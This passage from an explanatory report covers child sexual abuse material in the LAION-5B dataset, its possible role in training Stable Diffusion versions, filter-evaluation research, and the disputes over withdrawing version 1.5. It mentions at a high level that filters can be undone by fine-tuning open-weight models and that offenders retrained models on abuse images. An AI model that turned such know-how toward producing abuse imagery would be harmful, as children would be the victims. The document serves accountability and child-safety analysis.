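Outsiders could check LAION's work far more easily than Amazon's. Thiel could search LAION-5B without LAION's permission, and anyone can test the arithmetic in LAION's account of the repair. The public had to wait for Amazon to review its own reports, and nobody outside the company can verify the figure of 4,376. Amazon says it scanned "billions of pieces" of content, which is too vague to calculate a rate and compare it with LAION's.

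The confirmed images support Thiel's suspicion that abuse material also turns up in data that companies keep secret. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported possible CSAM in theirs. Anthropic said it scanned its data but had reported none, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful of reports". NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later counted more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data besides Amazon's.

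Thiel wants closed training data to be open to public audit too, and not only for child safety. Companies could do part of this with a method like the one LAION used for its repair, by letting a child-protection body compare hashes of their training images with its own lists, without publishing the images or their addresses. Developers were already becoming more secretive when Thiel spoke to Hendrix in December 2023. Thiel said newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved in some respects, but their makers disclosed less about how they had trained them.

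## Whether the abuse images shaped Stable Diffusion, and who answers for the model

The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models published which parts of LAION-5B they had used. Abuse images could have entered the training through those parts, but how many did is unknown because nobody has published a count of such images for each part of the index.

### Which versions used which images

Version 1 of Stable Diffusion is a series of five models, numbered 1.1 to 1.5. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the university research group that helped create the series, lists the training data for the first four. The developers trained version 1.1 on the English part of LAION-5B, about 2.32 billion image-text pairs, and then on 170 million high-resolution images from the whole index. For version 1.2, they trained 1.1 further on larger images with English captions that software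 had rated as attractive and probably free of watermarks. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both continued from 1.2. Version 1.5 also continued from 1.2, using another subset chosen for visual appeal, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. It therefore built on whatever versions 1.1 and 1.2 had learned from the broader data.

None of the listed selection steps excluded sexual images. Thiel told Hendrix that the first models' training data included images LAION's software had tagged as sexual, and that most of the CSAM his team found was among those tagged images. Dropping them would have kept out most of the CSAM the team found, though perhaps a smaller share of what it missed.

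The developers also may not have used every image in the English part. The first stage took 237,000 training steps. If each step used 2,048 images, the only batch size CompVis gives, the model trained on about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of that part. At that rate, the second stage would have drawn about 397 million times from a pool of 170 million images, using each more than twice on average. Version 1.5 may therefore have trained on a particular abuse image several times or not at all.

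Stability AI trained version 2, released in late 2022, from scratch. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes a subset of LAION-5B from which the company had removed explicit pornography using LAION's own detector. The company then trained version 2.1 further with a looser filter setting. Stability AI said the filter only partly dealt with the adult, violent and sexual content in the dataset. A pornography filter does not check images against lists of known CSAM, but this one probably removed much of what Thiel's team later found.

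Other companies' use of LAION data is harder to establish. Google told 404 Media that no version of Imagen had used LAION-5B, and that only the unreleased first version, trained on LAION-400M, had used any LAION data. Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) reported that Midjourney, another image generator, also used LAION-5B, but its maker did not respond to questions. OpenAI told Forbes that it did not train on any LAION dataset.

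### Who released version 1.5

When the Stanford report came out, Stability AI told 404 Media that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability AI said it had trained its own models on "a filtered subset" of LAION-5B, then trained them further to reduce unwanted behaviour, and that it filtered both requests and results on its own service.

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, but Stability AI was closely involved. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread about the release, Hugging Face employee julien-c reported that Stability AI had asked the site to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. Stability AI soon withdrew the request. Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had developed Stable Diffusion, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power to retrain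 it. Stability AI also paid for the computing behind the dataset, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

Stability AI claimed the model as its property in 2022, then in 2023 pointed to Runway as the company that released it. The two statements can both be true, since one company can own a model that another releases. But Stability AI paid for the training and claimed the model, so it has a weak case for disclaiming responsibility for the training data.

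"Filtered subset" accurately describes version 2 but is a poor description of the first public Stable Diffusion, a version 1 model released in August 2022. In a letter hosted by Vote Smart, Representative Anna Eshoo blamed Stability AI for that "unsafe release" and urged the White House to consider export controls. The company now makes a more careful claim in *Stable Safety*, which promises filtered training data in versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI" and so leaves out models it made with others.

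### Learning from abuse images or combining other images

Before the Stanford report, the usual theory was that image generators produced CSAM by combining two things they had learned separately: what children look like and what adult sexual activity looks like. Image generators often combine concepts. The example in CompVis' model card is an astronaut riding a horse, a scene that few real photographs can have shown. But the ability is uneven, and according to the same card, the model has trouble rendering a red cube on top of a blue sphere.

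Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave this theory as the reason for filtering version 2, a year before anyone had confirmed CSAM in LAION-5B. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes his argument that an open model cannot have both children and sexual content: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" ("not safe for work", here meaning sexual material). Stability AI removed the sexual images, and some users accused it of censorship.

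Thiel's finding raised a second possibility, that the models had learned from images of real abuse. IEEE Spectrum wrote that AI models can make such material because "they've seen examples before". Thiel's report was more cautious. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, it said the amount of CSAM found did not necessarily mean that the material "drastically influences the output of the model above and beyond" the model's ability to combine sexual activity and children. It added that the material probably still had some influence. When Thiel explained to Hendrix why the first models could produce CSAM, he listed the abuse images along with ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual images.

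Combination is more likely to be the main cause, because LAION tagged roughly 175 million images as sexual, while the known links to CSAM number a few thousand at most. But a few direct examples of a rare combination could teach a model more than their share of the data suggests. Measuring their effect would require training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the abuse images, then comparing what they produce. Almost nobody could do that lawfully, and no such comparison has been published.

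The case for a direct effect is stronger for images that recur in the data. Thiel told 404 Media that this repetition could lead a model to produce pictures resembling the people in those images. The version 1 developers at CompVis reported that they had taken no extra steps to remove duplicates and that the model had partly memorised ordinary pictures that occurred more than once. That makes Thiel's concern plausible, although he did not show that Stable Diffusion had reproduced a victim's likeness. Doing so would seriously harm the victim even if the abuse images had added almost nothing to the model's general abilities.

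Offenders can also train a model on abuse images themselves after its release. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a June 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, had already described how people misused open image generators to make CSAM. Some had trained their own versions on real abuse images to depict particular victims, according to IEEE Spectrum. A picture from an altered model is therefore poor evidence of what the original model learned from LAION-5B.

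What developers need to remove from training data depends on how models became able to generate CSAM. If the models learned mainly from abuse images, removing images that match lists of known CSAM, as LAION did for Re-LAION-5B, would eliminate much of the danger. If they mainly combine what they learned from other images, developers would also have to remove either the sexual images or the pictures of children.

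### Testing the removal of children's pictures

Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, recommend keeping pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow such recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested whether this would work in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025).

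They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children, using the images, their captions or both. The best found 94 percent. At that rate, it would miss three million in a dataset with 50 million pictures of children.

The team then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. Testing whether the models could make CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in that, like CSAM, combines a child with something else. They tried to get such pictures from each model, and human raters judged the results.

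Filtering made the pictures only slightly harder to get. Creţu and colleagues concluded that it gave limited protection to closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. It gave no protection to open-weight models, because anyone who has the model can train it on pictures of children, even if the filter missed nothing. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing young women and ordinary subjects connected with children, such as playgrounds.

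The stand-in is good evidence about the filter, since a filter that can't keep children with glasses out of a model's output is unlikely to be a dependable safeguard against CSAM. It doesn't show how hard CSAM would be to produce, because glasses are a small addition to a face and appear in many ordinary photographs, while sexual content may be easier or harder for a model to combine with a child. The experiment also doesn't settle the dispute over LAION-5B, because the team removed pictures of children in general and so didn't test what difference a thousand abuse images make.

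Stricter filters work better but make a model less useful. Creţu and colleagues note that an earlier team removed all pictures of people from its training data and then could not get its model to draw anyone. Few users would want such a model. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for version 2, which limited the model less, but other researchers later showed that the version 2 models could still produce explicit pictures.

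### The calls to withdraw version 1.5

LAION took its index down at once, but the models remained available. In late December 2023 Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models", but that he knew of no platform that had removed one. He called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "toxic base-level model" and thought that people had built thousands of other models on it, many to make explicit images. In the previous couple of months he had seen at least five cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

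The Stanford report recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on version 1.5 if those models had no safeguards. Thiel told Fortune that legitimate platforms could do this, particularly with models that people often used to make abusive images. Forbes quotes the report as calling the removal of material from the models themselves "the most difficult task". A trained model does not store each picture as a separate file that someone could delete. Mostaque said in 2022 that it was much easier to add content to a model than to take it out.

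404 Media pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has previously required companies to delete models, especially in cases about children's data. Such an order could make a company delete its own copy, but it would do little about an open-weight model that millions of people have already downloaded.

The platforms did not act on the recommendation for months. Hugging Face told PBS in December 2023 that it regularly worked with regulators and child-safety groups to remove abusive material. Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI pornography, did not reply. In August 2024 IEEE Spectrum reported that people had downloaded version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than six million times in a month, more than any other image generator on the site. When asked why it still hosted the model, Hugging Face said it did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged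 people to use a safer variant.

Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released Re-LAION-5B. It told ABC News that this was a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway about the model a few days before the removal. The timing suggests that his questions had an effect, but Runway did not mention child safety. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model.

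Civitai kept its copy. A spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company did not know what data had gone into version 1.5 and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. The first reason is weak, because the model's public description named the LAION subset. Evidence of misuse was also easy to find. In December 2023, 404 Media had reported that people were using Civitai to make images that "could be considered child pornography", though it did not link them all to version 1.5.

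Copies also remain on Hugging Face, even though Runway ended the official release. A community account reposted version 1.5 within ten days of Runway's removal, and Hugging Face has since shown 2.36 million downloads for it. A copy that Hugging Face itself had converted for Apple devices was also still online in 2026.

Two AI safety experts proposed in IEEE Spectrum that the law should require platforms to remove any model known to have trained on CSAM or capable of producing it. The first test would cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 if it trained on any of the abuse images, which is likely, though the published records do not prove it. The second could cover almost any general-purpose open-weight image generator, since Creţu and colleagues found that users could restore what a filter had removed. Thiel also wanted platforms to withdraw the unsafe models, but he told Hendrix that lawmakers should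 focus on transparency and not necessarily on strict rules about distribution or hosting.

### The law on image generators

Lloyd Richardson of C3P asked Forbes whether a model trained on illegal material is itself illegal. US law bans stored data that can be converted into an abuse image, but it is unclear whether that ban could cover a model that might, at most, reproduce near-copies of a few of its training images.

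American prosecutors have brought charges against users. In May 2024 the Justice Department charged a Wisconsin man with crimes related to making and distributing AI-generated CSAM, alleging that he had made 13,000 images with Stable Diffusion. GZERO Media (2024) described it as the first federal case about wholly AI-generated images. A court can decide a case like this without deciding whether the model's makers did something wrong.

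Britain has gone further by making it a crime to adapt a model to make CSAM or to distribute such a model, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Developing a model to make hyper-realistic CSAM can bring up to five years in prison. On this description, the law targets people who tailor a model for abuse and probably does not cover someone who only hosts the original version 1.5. A government spokesperson described the ban more broadly, as covering AI models that people use to generate such images.

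The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) called on the European Union to act after its analysts found more AI-made child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation, *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the counts as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025. Because the newer figure covers only six months, the monthly average had risen to about 2.8 times the 2025 level.

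The IWF counted only the images it identified, so the rise may partly reflect where its analysts looked and what people reported. The count excludes videos, which the IWF says are also increasing. It also does not show which models made the images or what data their developers used. Some images may have come from version 1.5 or its descendants, and others from models trained without LAION-5B.
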